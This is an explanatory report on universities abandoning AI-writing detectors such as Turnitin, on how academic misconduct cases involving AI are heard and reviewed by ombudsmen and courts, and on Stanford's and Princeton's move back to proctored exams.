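The University of Cape Town's Senate Teaching and Learning Committee endorsed a framework for AI in education in June 2025 and agreed to stop using Turnitin's AI score from October 1. Brandon Collier-Reed, the deputy vice-chancellor for teaching and learning, told staff and students that the scores were unreliable and put trust and fairness at risk, according to Nozulela (2025), in *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score*. The framework took more than a year of consultation and promotes oral exams, observed group work, and assignments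 in which students disclose their AI use and reflect on it. Critics quoted by Mashinini (2025), in *UCT scraps flawed AI detectors*, thought the university had acted too late.

Curtin University switched off Turnitin's AI detector on all its campuses on January 1, 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) told students that the change was about trust, clarity and better assessment, and did not mention wrongly flagged work. The deputy vice-chancellor's office did cite unreliable detection in its guidance for staff, *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026*, which also forbids them to use other companies' detectors. Curtin now relies on supervised assessments, such as exams and interactive orals, to verify what students have learned. For unsupervised work, it encourages software that records how a student writes, such as Turnitin Clarity, which is made by the same company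 as the detector.

Washington State University canceled its subscription to Turnitin's AI detector in the middle of a semester. Davis (2026), a vice provost, told instructors on February 11 in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that six other research universities had banned the tool in misconduct cases: the University of California, Berkeley, Colorado State, Indiana, Michigan State, Oregon State and the University of Washington. Davis also gave reasons from the university's own experience. It had run 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in fall 2024, so a 1% false positive rate could have produced almost 1,500 wrong flags. Students were increasingly distressed and angry about accusations, and because they could not see the score, they had no chance to raise a problem before the instructor did.

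From 2023 to 2025, 33% of the AI cases before Davis's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The university already prohibited instructors from relying on a detector alone, but that rule had not protected these students from being accused. Davis treated the cases as harm from false positives, but a lack of evidence against a student does not show that the student wrote the essay.

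Faculty members objected that nobody had warned or consulted them about the cancellation. The Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that some considered the score a useful checkpoint for deciding which essays to compare with a student's earlier writing. Others pointed out that online courses with a lot of writing cannot easily move to in-person assessment. The Senate explained that the timing depended on the subscription's renewal date. Davis recommended including supervised work in assessments and warned that even expert human readers can wrongly flag 4% or more of human-written texts.

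The University of the Free State, in South Africa, announced on May 21, 2026, that it would stop using detectors on July 1. Du Toit (2026), writing for the university, cites concerns about accuracy, bias and due process. Anthea Rhoda, the deputy vice-chancellor for academic affairs, said the university would rely on academic judgment and better assessment, and it encouraged more oral, practical and reflective work. According to Mbatyazwa (2026), in *University of the Free State removes AI detection tools over accuracy concerns*, a member of the student council said the council had suggested removing the detectors because many students had had their own writing flagged. He wanted supervisors to check authorship by asking students about what they had written.

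In all six cases, instructors became responsible for the checking that software had done. Asking 200 students about their essays takes far longer than reading 200 scores, and few of the announcements included more time for instructors.

By 2026 some universities were dropping detectors for reasons other than accuracy. The University of New England, in Australia, switched off its detector that February and said its new assessment design had made the tool unnecessary. Students there may use AI freely in learning tasks, and the university checks what they know through supervised tasks. Arcadia University, in the United States, did not renew its AI detection contract because the new terms gave Turnitin a permanent license to use student papers to develop products, including AI products.

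The University of Southampton will stop using Turnitin altogether after the 2026–27 academic year over proposed terms that the university said would have let the company train AI on student work. Turnitin denied using student work to train its Clarity product but said it might use anonymized submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026).

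### The case for keeping a detector

Turnitin has said since it launched its detector that a score should only prompt an instructor to look further. After several Australian universities had investigated students whose work the software flagged, James Thorley, a vice president at the company, said in iTnews' *Australian universities' hits and misses detecting ChatGPT in assignments* that nobody should treat the report as the only evidence. On this view, a university that punishes students on the basis of a score is misusing the product, and should correct its procedure rather than stop using the detector.

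The University of Melbourne still takes this position. Its deputy vice-chancellor for education told Farrago that staff must consider other evidence before reporting a student. The university's guidance, *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, advises staff to concentrate on scores of 20% or more and to consider whether the subject or the student's style tends to be formulaic. The student union's advocacy service says training and policy changes in 2025 improved matters, which suggests a university can reduce misuse of a detector without dropping it.

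However, human review takes time. One Melbourne tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation takes about two hours. An instructor with no time to investigate can only ignore a high detector score or pass it on.

Several South African universities have kept detectors too. According to ITWeb, academics at Unisa review the detector's output before referring a case, and a college committee validates the report before it goes to the disciplinary office. These checks should stop many weak cases like those that reached the hearing boards at Washington State. North-West University considers the tools a useful first indicator and cites an accuracy of over 98% and a false positive rate below 1%, which closely match Turnitin's own figures.

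Some instructors want a detector mainly as a deterrent. In *A brief update*, Mills describes opposing detectors for two years before starting to use Turnitin in online writing courses. A student had kept submitting work that was clearly not his, along with a document history showing him typing it. He admitted using AI only after he realized that Mills would not give him credit and that, if he appealed, the college would run his work through a detector. Mills does not treat a detector score as proof, and gives students the benefit of the doubt if they can discuss the essay and show how they wrote it.

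In fall 2025 the software flagged many more of Mills's students, and she often ended up apologizing to them. But none of the students who answered her anonymous survey opposed detection, though they knew she had chosen to use it. Her courses had no class meetings, so she could not move the writing into the classroom.

Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* offers some evidence that detection deters students from submitting AI writing. Reagle ran Pangram on short reading responses from one university course. Pangram flagged none of 228 responses from 2019 to spring 2022. This adds usefully to the published tests because the texts are real coursework, although the sample cannot rule out a false positive rate of about 1%. In fall 2025, Pangram flagged 21 of 50 responses. The next semester Reagle told students that he was checking every response and gave zeros for AI writing,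 and Pangram flagged 3 of 50.

The fall is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. Reagle also required students to share the version histories of their drafts, and an unusual number dropped his courses after hearing the policy. Those who stayed may have become better at hiding their AI use. He received his lowest teaching evaluations since 2019 and now plans to replace much of the writing with quizzes. Even an instructor who trusts his detector may decide that the drawbacks of enforcing a ban with it outweigh the benefits.

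### No reliable count

Nobody has published a sound count of universities that have dropped detectors. The closest is a Canadian comparison by Ho and colleagues from October 2026. Of 14 research universities, seven discouraged detectors or did not support them, and seven did not mention them. Of 13 polytechnics, three discouraged detectors, three permitted them with caution, and seven did not mention them. These figures cover only stated positions, so they do not separate universities that dropped a detector from those that never enabled one.

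Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, classified 55 policy documents on AI, almost half of them British. Sixteen rejected detectors, five allowed them only as an indicator, one required them, and 32 took no position. These counts don't show how many universities held each position, because nine of the documents come from King's College London and about ten are policies of publishers or journals.

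The larger counts come from websites with something to sell. GradPilot, which offers to check students' essays for AI before they submit them, lists 12 American universities that disabled Turnitin's detector in *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools* (2025). The list includes New York University, although GradPilot itself says the university did not find the tool effective enough to license. AcademicJobs' *What AI Detector Do Colleges Use in 2026?* claims that more than 50 institutions have disabled or banned detectors. It also lists Yale and Berkeley as users, but GradPilot lists Yale among the universities that disabled the tool, and Davis names Berkeley among those that banned it. Turnitin could probably settle the question, since it knew in July 2023 what share of its customers had the detector enabled.

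### Why it took three years

Universities that had not opted out of Turnitin's AI detector in April 2023 had to decide to stop using it, and their announcements suggest that they often waited for an occasion, such as a contract renewal. Baylor University's *AI Detection Added to Turnitin* (2023) describes the feature as temporarily available through December 2023, but at Washington State it was later a separate subscription that needed renewal. Budgets added pressure to stop, and Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) links the end of the university's whole Turnitin license to budget cuts as well as to privacy, equity and how well the software works.

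Universities also needed a replacement for the detector. Cape Town spent more than a year on its framework, and Curtin and New England dropped the detector as part of a wider redesign of assessment. Local experience also made the old objections harder to dismiss. In 2023 Vanderbilt could only estimate how many students a detector might wrongly flag, but by 2026 Washington State had three years of failed cases. Some universities also followed others. Murdoch University told students in *Using Generative AI in your studies* (2026) that it had disabled AI reports to align with other universities in Western Australia.

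Detectors improved over the same period, but there is no clear case of a university switching one back on for that reason. The University of the Witwatersrand, which never used detectors, told ITWeb it would reconsider if accurate enough tools became available. Mills asked her college to vet Pangram, and understood that the college was not going ahead for the time being. The University of Bristol told staff in 2025 that the technology had improved since its release, but the university was already using Turnitin's detector.

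One reason may be that the evidence from 2023 remained influential. In June 2026 the AI consultant Johan Steyn, speaking to ITWeb, cited Liang and colleagues' finding on second-language writers and argued that developers could not remove the bias from detectors. Isley and colleagues had found no sign of that bias in GPTZero.

A university could know about the better results for detectors and still refuse to use one, because few of those results are for Turnitin and even an accurate score doesn't show whether the instructor had allowed AI. In 2026, those are stronger reasons to refuse than the claim that no detector works.

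## Accusations, hearings and court rulings

A university that accuses a student of using AI has to prove it, whether or not it used a detector. The steps are much the same as in a plagiarism case. A marker becomes suspicious, the university notifies the student and gathers evidence, a panel holds a hearing, and the student can appeal. A few students then go to an ombudsman or a court. But unlike in a plagiarism case, there is no matching source to compare with the essay, so the panel has to work out from other evidence how the student wrote it.

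### From suspicion to notice

Markers may suspect AI because of a detector score, a source that does not exist, or an answer that reads like ChatGPT's. One tutor told Farrago that in early cases at the University of Melbourne, a detector score of 20% or 30% was enough for a marker to raise the essay with the course convenor. The tutor also described backlogs of several months and pressure on markers to refer fewer cases.

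Some British universities coped with the volume of cases by asking departments to investigate informally before starting formal proceedings. *Universities are cheating over investigating cheating*, published on the British higher education website Wonkhe, reports that nobody told students called in for a "chat about their essay" that they could get advice from their students' union or bring a friend. A quick conversation can clear up a mistake, but a student who doesn't know she is under suspicion may say something that a panel later treats as an admission.

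The *Casework note* on AI complaints from the OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, applies the usual rules on written notice to AI cases. Under the note, the university should share its evidence with the student, including any detector report. It should also say whether it suspects the whole essay or part of it, and which feature of the work raised the suspicion, so that the student can respond to more than a detector's percentage score.

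Delay also makes it harder for students to defend themselves. A Melbourne student told Farrago that the allegation arrived in March, four months after they submitted the essay. The evidence was inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50%. At the hearing, which lasted about five minutes, the student had to answer only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. This left the student to explain the software's result, when the university should have been explaining its case. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

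### What counts as evidence

The university bears the burden of proof throughout, but the student has most of the evidence about how she wrote an essay, so in practice the burden can easily shift to her. If a panel expects drafts and she kept none, she may look guilty even though the university has proved nothing.

Notes, drafts and a document's version history can show an argument developing over several days. The OIA suggests that universities ask for them explicitly and, if they rely on a file's metadata, explain what they think it shows. This evidence is not conclusive, because a student can type out ChatGPT's text by hand, as one of Mills's students apparently did. Missing drafts are even weaker evidence unless the university told students to keep them.

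A panel can also compare the essay with the student's earlier work. *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a set of anonymized decisions that the ombudsman (OIA) published in July 2025, describes a panel that gave an autistic student a zero after such a comparison. The panel had not shared some of the writing samples it used. The student had supplied planning notes and pointed out that the detector had also flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own. The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered this evidence or given sufficient reasons. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

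Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites this case and others and calls for official guidance that a detector score alone cannot justify a penalty. That would be a sensible rule, but it would not have protected this student, because the OIA was satisfied that the panel had engaged with the essay and had not relied only on the software. The student needed to see the other essays and have the planning notes taken seriously.

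Many universities question students orally, in what British universities call a viva. A viva tests whether a student understands the essay, which is not quite the same as having written it. Someone who used ChatGPT can study the text beforehand, while a student who wrote her own essay may have forgotten the details. In another of the published cases, an international student received a zero following a viva held long after submission. The university had shared none of its evidence in advance, and the examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the work. The student had used Grammarly, believing that the university allowed it as language support, and the university never properly addressed this. The OIA decided the viva alone was not enough to establish misconduct.

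An admission is much stronger evidence, if the student actually made it. One student told examiners in a viva that AI had helped to write their dissertation, which they had not declared on the submission form. The OIA rejected the student's complaint because the policy was clear, the university had drawn the student's attention to it, and the panel had considered draft notes and written responses as well as the admission. The student was disappointed to get no credit for honesty.

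In a different case, the university said that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. According to the viva transcript, the student had said only that they used Google to find synonyms. The university also considered no notes or drafts, although it had promised in its own procedures to ask for them. The OIA recommended a fresh decision, though it considered a separate finding of collusion reasonable. Without the transcript, the panel's summary would have been the only account of what the student said, so recording or transcribing vivas protects students.

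### References that do not exist

An invented reference is the closest thing in an AI case to a text match in a plagiarism case, because anyone can look for the source. It proves only that the reference is wrong, but panels often treat it as proof that AI wrote the essay. In a British case, a postgraduate student blamed false references on poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still gave the false references significant weight. It offered to reconsider after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) raised concerns that the university had not explained why the student's evidence was unpersuasive.

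The Council of State, the highest education court in the Netherlands, checked a student's references itself. The student, who studied marketing at the University of Groningen, had submitted a thesis with AI-generated errors in the bibliography. He admitted this immediately and explained that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganize the finished list. An earlier version contained no invented sources, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). The university still found fraud, partly because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the bibliography, and it concluded that AI had made these up too. The judge searched for them online and found a relevant academic source for each, with the right author and year.

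OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026) reported that the court ruled for the student on August 12, 2026, holding that the university should have had doubts. Two other students lost AI cases there the same summer. Dutch universities may also have to meet a higher standard of proof than the balance of probabilities usual in England. In a non-AI exam case at the Open Universiteit, a student argued that settled Council of State case law requires proof of fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Under that standard, a panel that thinks a student probably used AI should still clear her.

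A university could avoid some of this difficulty by charging students with what it can prove. If its rules already penalize false references, it does not need to show that a chatbot produced them. It would still have to consider whether the student was dishonest or only careless before choosing a penalty.

### British hearings and appeals

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (November 2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities. It found that universities increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Those safeguards matter because, as published complaints show, a university can hold a viva too late or record an admission that the student never made.

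Fairbairn and Sokol (2026), in *UK universities’ academic misconduct procedures are not fair*, surveyed 12 lawyers who work on misconduct cases. Eleven did not think panel members received adequate training. Nine thought panels lacked a good understanding of the burden and standard of proof, and ten did not believe that universities presume students innocent. One wrote that universities' testimony is typically accepted automatically, while students have to prove everything they say.

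The sample is very small, and eight of the 12 lawyers had represented only students. Lawyers also see the cases where something has gone wrong or the penalty is severe. The OIA sees a wider range of cases and is less critical. In 2025 it found 61% of complaints about academic discipline not justified, and said that universities often have well-established processes that lead to fair decisions. The 61% covers all academic misconduct, not just AI, and the OIA does not see cases that universities resolved themselves. Neither source shows how often ordinary panels get AI cases wrong.

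After a panel's decision, the student normally appeals within the university. Some appeals succeed. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, in Texas, overturned an F given for allegedly submitting AI-generated work. The British cases above involve only students whose appeals had been rejected, because students must finish the university's internal procedure before the ombudsman will review a complaint.

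### Nearly 6,000 cases at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) opened misconduct cases faster than it could investigate them. Internal documents seen by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, show that ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct across its nine campuses in 2024, and that about 90% of the referrals concerned AI (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*).

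The roughly 6,000 cases at ACU were allegations of every kind of misconduct, and some were presumably correct. One student can also have several cases. The documents therefore do not show that ACU wrongly accused 6,000 students, as people often say. The article's headline and summary make this mistake easy because they mention wrongful accusations alongside the figure of about 6,000. ACU would not disclose how many students it had wrongly accused.

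Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor at ACU, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said that investigators had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved unauthorized or undisclosed AI use. If there were 6,000 referrals, about 1,500 were dismissed. The number of innocent students could be lower or higher than that, because ACU may have dismissed some cases for lack of evidence and may have wrongly found other students guilty.

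The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 did not. Unless investigators often changed the charge, ACU could therefore have confirmed at most 600 breaches that did not involve AI and, by Broadley's account, about the same number that did. Adding the 1,500 dismissals still leaves about 3,300 referrals unaccounted for. Either the internal figures were wrong, as the university maintained, or many cases ended with neither a confirmed breach nor a dismissal, perhaps with advice to the student or no decision.

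Several students described having to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. Broadley said the university had since ended this practice. One paramedic student submitted dozens of pages of evidence against a Turnitin report that scored an essay at 84%. When the student asked the university for more evidence, it sent a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

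Broadley said ACU had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin was the sole evidence, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Students also reported waiting months for an outcome. ACU told one of them that ten weeks was within the time allowed, citing the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. A nursing student waited six months to be cleared, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. She believes this is partly why she didn't get one, although she cannot be sure.

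ACU dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had not always been timely and said the university had since made significant improvements.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

In November 2024, Orion Newby, an autistic freshman at Adelphi University in New York State, received a zero for a history essay. He had written it with help from a tutor in the university's support program for autistic students. His professor reported him for using Grammarly to generate the essay, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written.

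On December 3, Adelphi's academic integrity officer notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or he could not register for courses. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as "responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence sufficient.

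Newby went to court, and on January 28, 2026, a judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. The opinion, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), criticizes both the evidence and the procedure. In the judge's view, the professor's email undermined the "strength and substance" of his accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason".

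Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, whether a score of 100% can prove misconduct, or whether Newby wrote the essay. The criticism of the evidence is also open to question. Newby had argued that the professor disavowed the charge. In the quoted passages, however, the professor says he expected someone else to decide, which is mainly a complaint about the procedure, and he never says he was wrong about AI.

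The criticism of the procedure applies more easily to other universities. Adelphi's code of conduct gave students the right to an adviser of their choice, but Newby did not get one. The code also promised a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a decision based on the preponderance of the evidence, but the officer had not considered Newby's detector results. The right to appeal was meaningless because the same person issued the finding and heard the appeal. Adelphi argued that a separate academic integrity code governed the case. Marber found that the code of conduct also applied, since nothing in it excluded plagiarism.

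Newby's two detector scores of 0% were not necessarily good evidence, and neither they nor Adelphi's one score of 100% could prove who wrote the essay. But a university that relies on one detector cannot ignore the others, and considering Newby's results might have led Adelphi to look for better evidence, such as drafts or the tutor's recollections.

### Yang and the University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024. The instructions allowed course materials but prohibited AI tools, naming ChatGPT as an example. The four faculty members who graded the exam suspected that he had used one. *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW, reports that they found his answers unlike his previous writing, with ideas the program had not taught.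 They also put the questions to ChatGPT and found examples and phrasing in its output that were nearly identical to his.

Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing before a panel of five faculty members and students. An advocate represented Yang, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. When the advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers to challenge the comparison, the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel did not create new evidence during hearings.

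The panel unanimously found that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and it expelled him. According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognize AI writing. A vice provost rejected Yang's appeal.

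On February 2, 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. Yang argued that the panel had interrupted him, limited his cross-examination and admitted unreliable evidence. He also argued that the university had not given him a link to some of the AI-generated material until the end of the hearing. The court found no breach of the university's procedures. It noted that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months, and found substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion.

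Not all of the evidence is strong. A good answer to a standard exam question may resemble ChatGPT's because both draw on the same textbooks. One check is to compare the other candidates' answers with the same output. If they were just as similar, the resemblance would be weak evidence of cheating. Graders can also be wrong about what AI writing looks like. Racket's *Did this student cheat or does the U have a weird vendetta* (2025) reported that Yang's adviser, who had been on the faculty for 45 years, saw no strong evidence of cheating.

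A year earlier, Yang's homework had contained what looked like an instruction to a chatbot to rewrite the text like a foreign student, "but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and received a warning, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. The earlier incident makes the graders' suspicion understandable, but it is not evidence of what he did in the exam.

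### Why the outcomes differed

Newby overturned Adelphi's penalty of a three-hour workshop, while Yang failed to overturn an expulsion from Minnesota. The rulings differed because the courts were reviewing how each university had reached its decision, not deciding who had used AI. Adelphi used a minimal procedure for a minor first offense and did not keep the promises in its own code. Minnesota held a full hearing before imposing its heaviest penalty.

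The evidence also differed. Adelphi had a detector score and an accuser who had expected someone else to judge the case. Minnesota had several kinds of evidence, and the graders testified in support of their accusation. The express ban on AI in Yang's exam settled only whether he had permission. He denied using AI at all, so the university still had to prove that he did.

American courts defer considerably to universities. New York judges ask whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. In Minnesota, the Court of Appeals asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's decision, not whether it would have reached the same conclusion. A federal court dismissed a separate lawsuit by Yang in October 2025. LCW reports that the court held that judges should interfere with academic discipline only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances.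 Under these tests, a university can win even if it was wrong about who wrote an essay, provided its procedure was fair and its reasoning sensible.

Judges elsewhere have looked more closely at students' work. Cursor describes the Dutch judge's search for sources as unusual, since the court normally checks mainly whether the university followed its rules. In Dubai, an appeal court appointed an expert to examine a master's thesis in law. The expert found references to court rulings that did not exist or that the student had presented incorrectly. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that Dubai's highest court upheld the student's dismissal from his program on October 29, 2026, almost three years after his university first accused him in December 2023. The student argued that AI detectors are unreliable, but the court held that this did not invalidate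 the other evidence.

### What outside review can correct

Courts and ombudsmen are good at correcting procedural faults. They can check whether a university shared its evidence, considered the student's reply and gave reasons. A court can annul the decision, as in Newby's case. The OIA usually recommends that the university reconsider the decision, and often that it also revise its procedures, which can help later students who never complain.

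Few students take academic discipline cases to the OIA. About 210 of the 4,234 complaints it received in 2025 (5%) concerned academic discipline, and only some of those involved AI. *Sharing learning from complaints* describes a "small but growing number" of AI cases, and the OIA says in its annual report that AI has not been an area of rapid growth. Universities, however, told the OIA that their own AI cases were rising. The OIA suggests that students may not bother to complain when the penalty is light or the university treats the case as a chance to learn. Most students who are wrongly given a warning or sent to a workshop therefore probably never get the decision corrected.

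Students who sue may also have to give up their privacy. A University of Michigan student sued after the university found that she had used AI, put her on probation and required her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She argued that instructors could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for AI. In July 2026 a federal judge refused to let her sue anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). To clear her name in court, she would have to let it be publicly linked to an accusation of cheating and details of her mental health.

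It is easier to clear a student's record than to make up the time lost to a case. The OIA closed cases in 81 days on average in 2025, but students must first exhaust their university's procedures. A fifth of the complaints it closed were ineligible, mostly because students had complained before finishing those procedures. Many of these students had started the internal process and felt they had waited too long. At Tilburg University, in the Netherlands, a student lost nearly a year to an unfounded plagiarism accusation and is now seeking €20,000, according to Linthorst (2026), in *Student eist 20 duizend euro van Tilburg University na mislukte beschuldiging*. Yang's expulsion ended his legal right to stay in the United States long before any court ruled on the expulsion.

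Outside reviewers also have no better way than the original panel to determine who wrote an essay. The OIA can examine whether a university marked work fairly, but not decide what mark it deserves. The Dutch judge could settle a factual question because the disputed sources were online. If a student wrote alone and kept no drafts, a reviewer has the same essay the panel had and usually less chance to question her while she still remembers writing it.

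## Honor codes and the return of supervised exams

A university that watches its students write does not have to determine afterwards who wrote the work. Nearly all universities already supervised their exams when ChatGPT appeared, but a few American ones had honor codes that left students to supervise one another. Stanford and Princeton, two of the best known, gave up that arrangement in 2026.

### How an honor code enforces itself

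An honor code is a system in which students pledge not to cheat and, at some universities, to report those who do. Most universities with honor codes still have staff supervise exams. Of the 23 institutions a Stanford committee heard from, seven had honor codes, and only Princeton, the University of Virginia and the California Institute of Technology left exams unsupervised, according to The Stanford Daily's *The Faculty Senate’s motion to permit proctoring next academic year, explained* (2023). When Harvard was planning its own honor code, a committee doubted that students would report each other and wanted teaching staff at exams, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College proposes modified honor code* (2013).

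Where exams are unsupervised, the honor code is a bargain between students and faculty. Under the code Stanford University used until 2023, preserved in its *Previous Honor Code*, students agreed not to give or receive aid in exams and to "take an active part" in seeing that others kept the code. In return, the faculty agreed not to proctor (supervise) exams or take "unusual and unreasonable precautions" against cheating. Princeton University's *Report from the Honor System Review Committee* (2018) describes the same two duties for students, to be honest and to hold others to the same standard.

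With no staff in the room, a student who cheats gets caught only if a classmate notices and then reports it. Suppose n classmates are close enough to see, each has a chance v of noticing, and each who notices has a chance r of reporting. If they act independently, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − vr)ⁿ

If a student who cheats has ten classmates, each with a 20% chance of noticing and a 10% chance of reporting what they notice, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If cheating becomes half as visible, that chance falls to about 10%. But if only 1% of those who notice would report it, the chance starts at 2%, and halving visibility lowers it only to 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an honor code can fail either because students don't see cheating or because they don't report it.

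WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* quotes Michael Gordin, the dean of Princeton's undergraduate college, who argued that AI makes it much easier to gain an unfair advantage and that cheating on a small device is "much harder for other students to observe". A student copying from a neighbor has to look at the neighbor's paper, while one with a phone only has to glance at her lap. Gordin blamed social media for students' reluctance to report cheating openly, writing that they feared their peers would shame them or publish their personal details online. AI therefore weakened the pledge by increasing the temptation to cheat, and it made cheating harder for other students to notice, but it did not directly affect whether they would report what they saw.

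### Stanford's revision

Stanford students proposed exams without proctors in January 1921, and the system began that June. From the start, it depended on students reporting each other. The proposal in the student newspaper acknowledged that "it takes courage for any student to report another", according to Stanford University's *Charge to the Academic Integrity Working Group*. A student committee set up in 1929 to look after the system seems to have disappeared within months, and by 1930 students were publicly worried that the system would collapse.

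In 2019 Stanford formed a committee of students, faculty and staff, later called the Committee of 12, to review its honor code and disciplinary process. The committee was ready to present recommendations in autumn 2021, but asked for more time because students objected to proctoring. In April 2023 it proposed a compromise of revising the code's text and studying proctoring for two to four years before deciding whether to adopt it. Five bodies had to agree: the Board on Judicial Affairs, the Undergraduate Senate, the Graduate Student Council, the Faculty Senate and the university's president.

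The Undergraduate Senate voted no on April 25. Juan Becerra, a member, told Inside Higher Ed that the study would obviously lead to proctoring and that students "just didn't want anything to do with" it. Two days later Richard Taylor, a mathematics professor, asked the Faculty Senate to use its own authority to allow proctoring starting that fall. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate approves changes to Honor Code, Judicial Charter* (2023) includes the text of the motion, which would give instructors "the right to engage in reasonable proctoring of in-person exams".

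The Faculty Senate passed the motion by 21 votes to 12, according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate moves to allow exam proctoring* (2023). Sarah Church, the vice provost for undergraduate education, called it the "nuclear option". Many opponents objected that the faculty had asked students for consent and then acted without it. Taylor replied that the faculty had delegated authority over exams to students in 1921 and could take it back. The Senate's chair, Kenneth Schultz, said that staff had researched the question and consulted the university's lawyers before concluding that the faculty had this power. The Graduate Student Council supported the motion. Many graduate students taught undergraduates and had seen the cheating themselves.

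The motion would lapse if all five bodies approved the committee's compromise, which called for a study of proctoring. If the undergraduates rejected the compromise, proctoring would go ahead without a study. A newly elected Undergraduate Senate unanimously approved the compromise on May 23, and President Marc Tessier-Lavigne approved it two days later, according to The Stanford Daily's *President approves new Honor Code, updating 102-year-old policy* (2023).

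Stanford's revised honor code took effect on September 1, 2023. It no longer required students to report one another, and it dropped the faculty's promise not to proctor. But instructors could proctor only as part of the study, so exams outside it had neither proctors nor students with a duty to report cheating.

The new Academic Integrity Working Group began the pilot in spring 2024 with seven courses. According to Stanford University's *Winter 2025 AIWG Progress Update* (2025), the pilot grew to 19 courses that fall, many of them large ones in science and engineering, and 21 in the winter. It reached 28 courses in spring 2025 and more than 50 that fall. The group trained the proctors, hired an outside consultant to collect feedback, and opened a testing center for students with disabilities who need different exam conditions. Seating charts let proctors raise a question with a student after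 the exam instead of interrupting it.

On April 23, 2026, Stanford's Faculty Senate voted unanimously to permit proctoring of in-person assessments. The undergraduate and graduate student bodies had already agreed. In the university's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who co-chairs the working group, describes an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who she said had to either cheat to keep up or report their peers. Instructors in the pilot said proctoring had clarified the rules and reduced students' frustration.

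The pilot showed that proctoring could work in practice, but it gave much weaker evidence on whether proctoring reduced cheating. The working group was supposed to assess both, but Stanford's account of the vote contains only impressions from instructors and students, and no comparison of cheating in supervised and unsupervised exams. Such a comparison would have been difficult. In Stanford University's *Faculty Senate hears report on proctoring pilot, academic integrity issues* (2025), Poehlmann explains that students had so rarely reported violations that the university had no reliable statistics on cheating, so the group relied on surveys before and after exams. In addition, instructors could volunteer their courses, and those who did probably already favored proctoring.

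Since September 1, 2026, Stanford instructors may proctor any in-person assessment but don't have to, according to Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring*. The university recommends that all sections of a course follow the same practice. The code's new sentence permits instructors "to proctor any in-person assessments", almost what Taylor's motion would have allowed three years earlier.

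### Princeton's vote

Princeton's faculty agreed to unsupervised exams in 1893, in a resolution that cited "a strong and growing student sentiment" against cheating, The Harvard Crimson reported. By 2026, staff supervised only individual and small-group exams, according to The College Fix's *Princeton might start proctoring exams again*.

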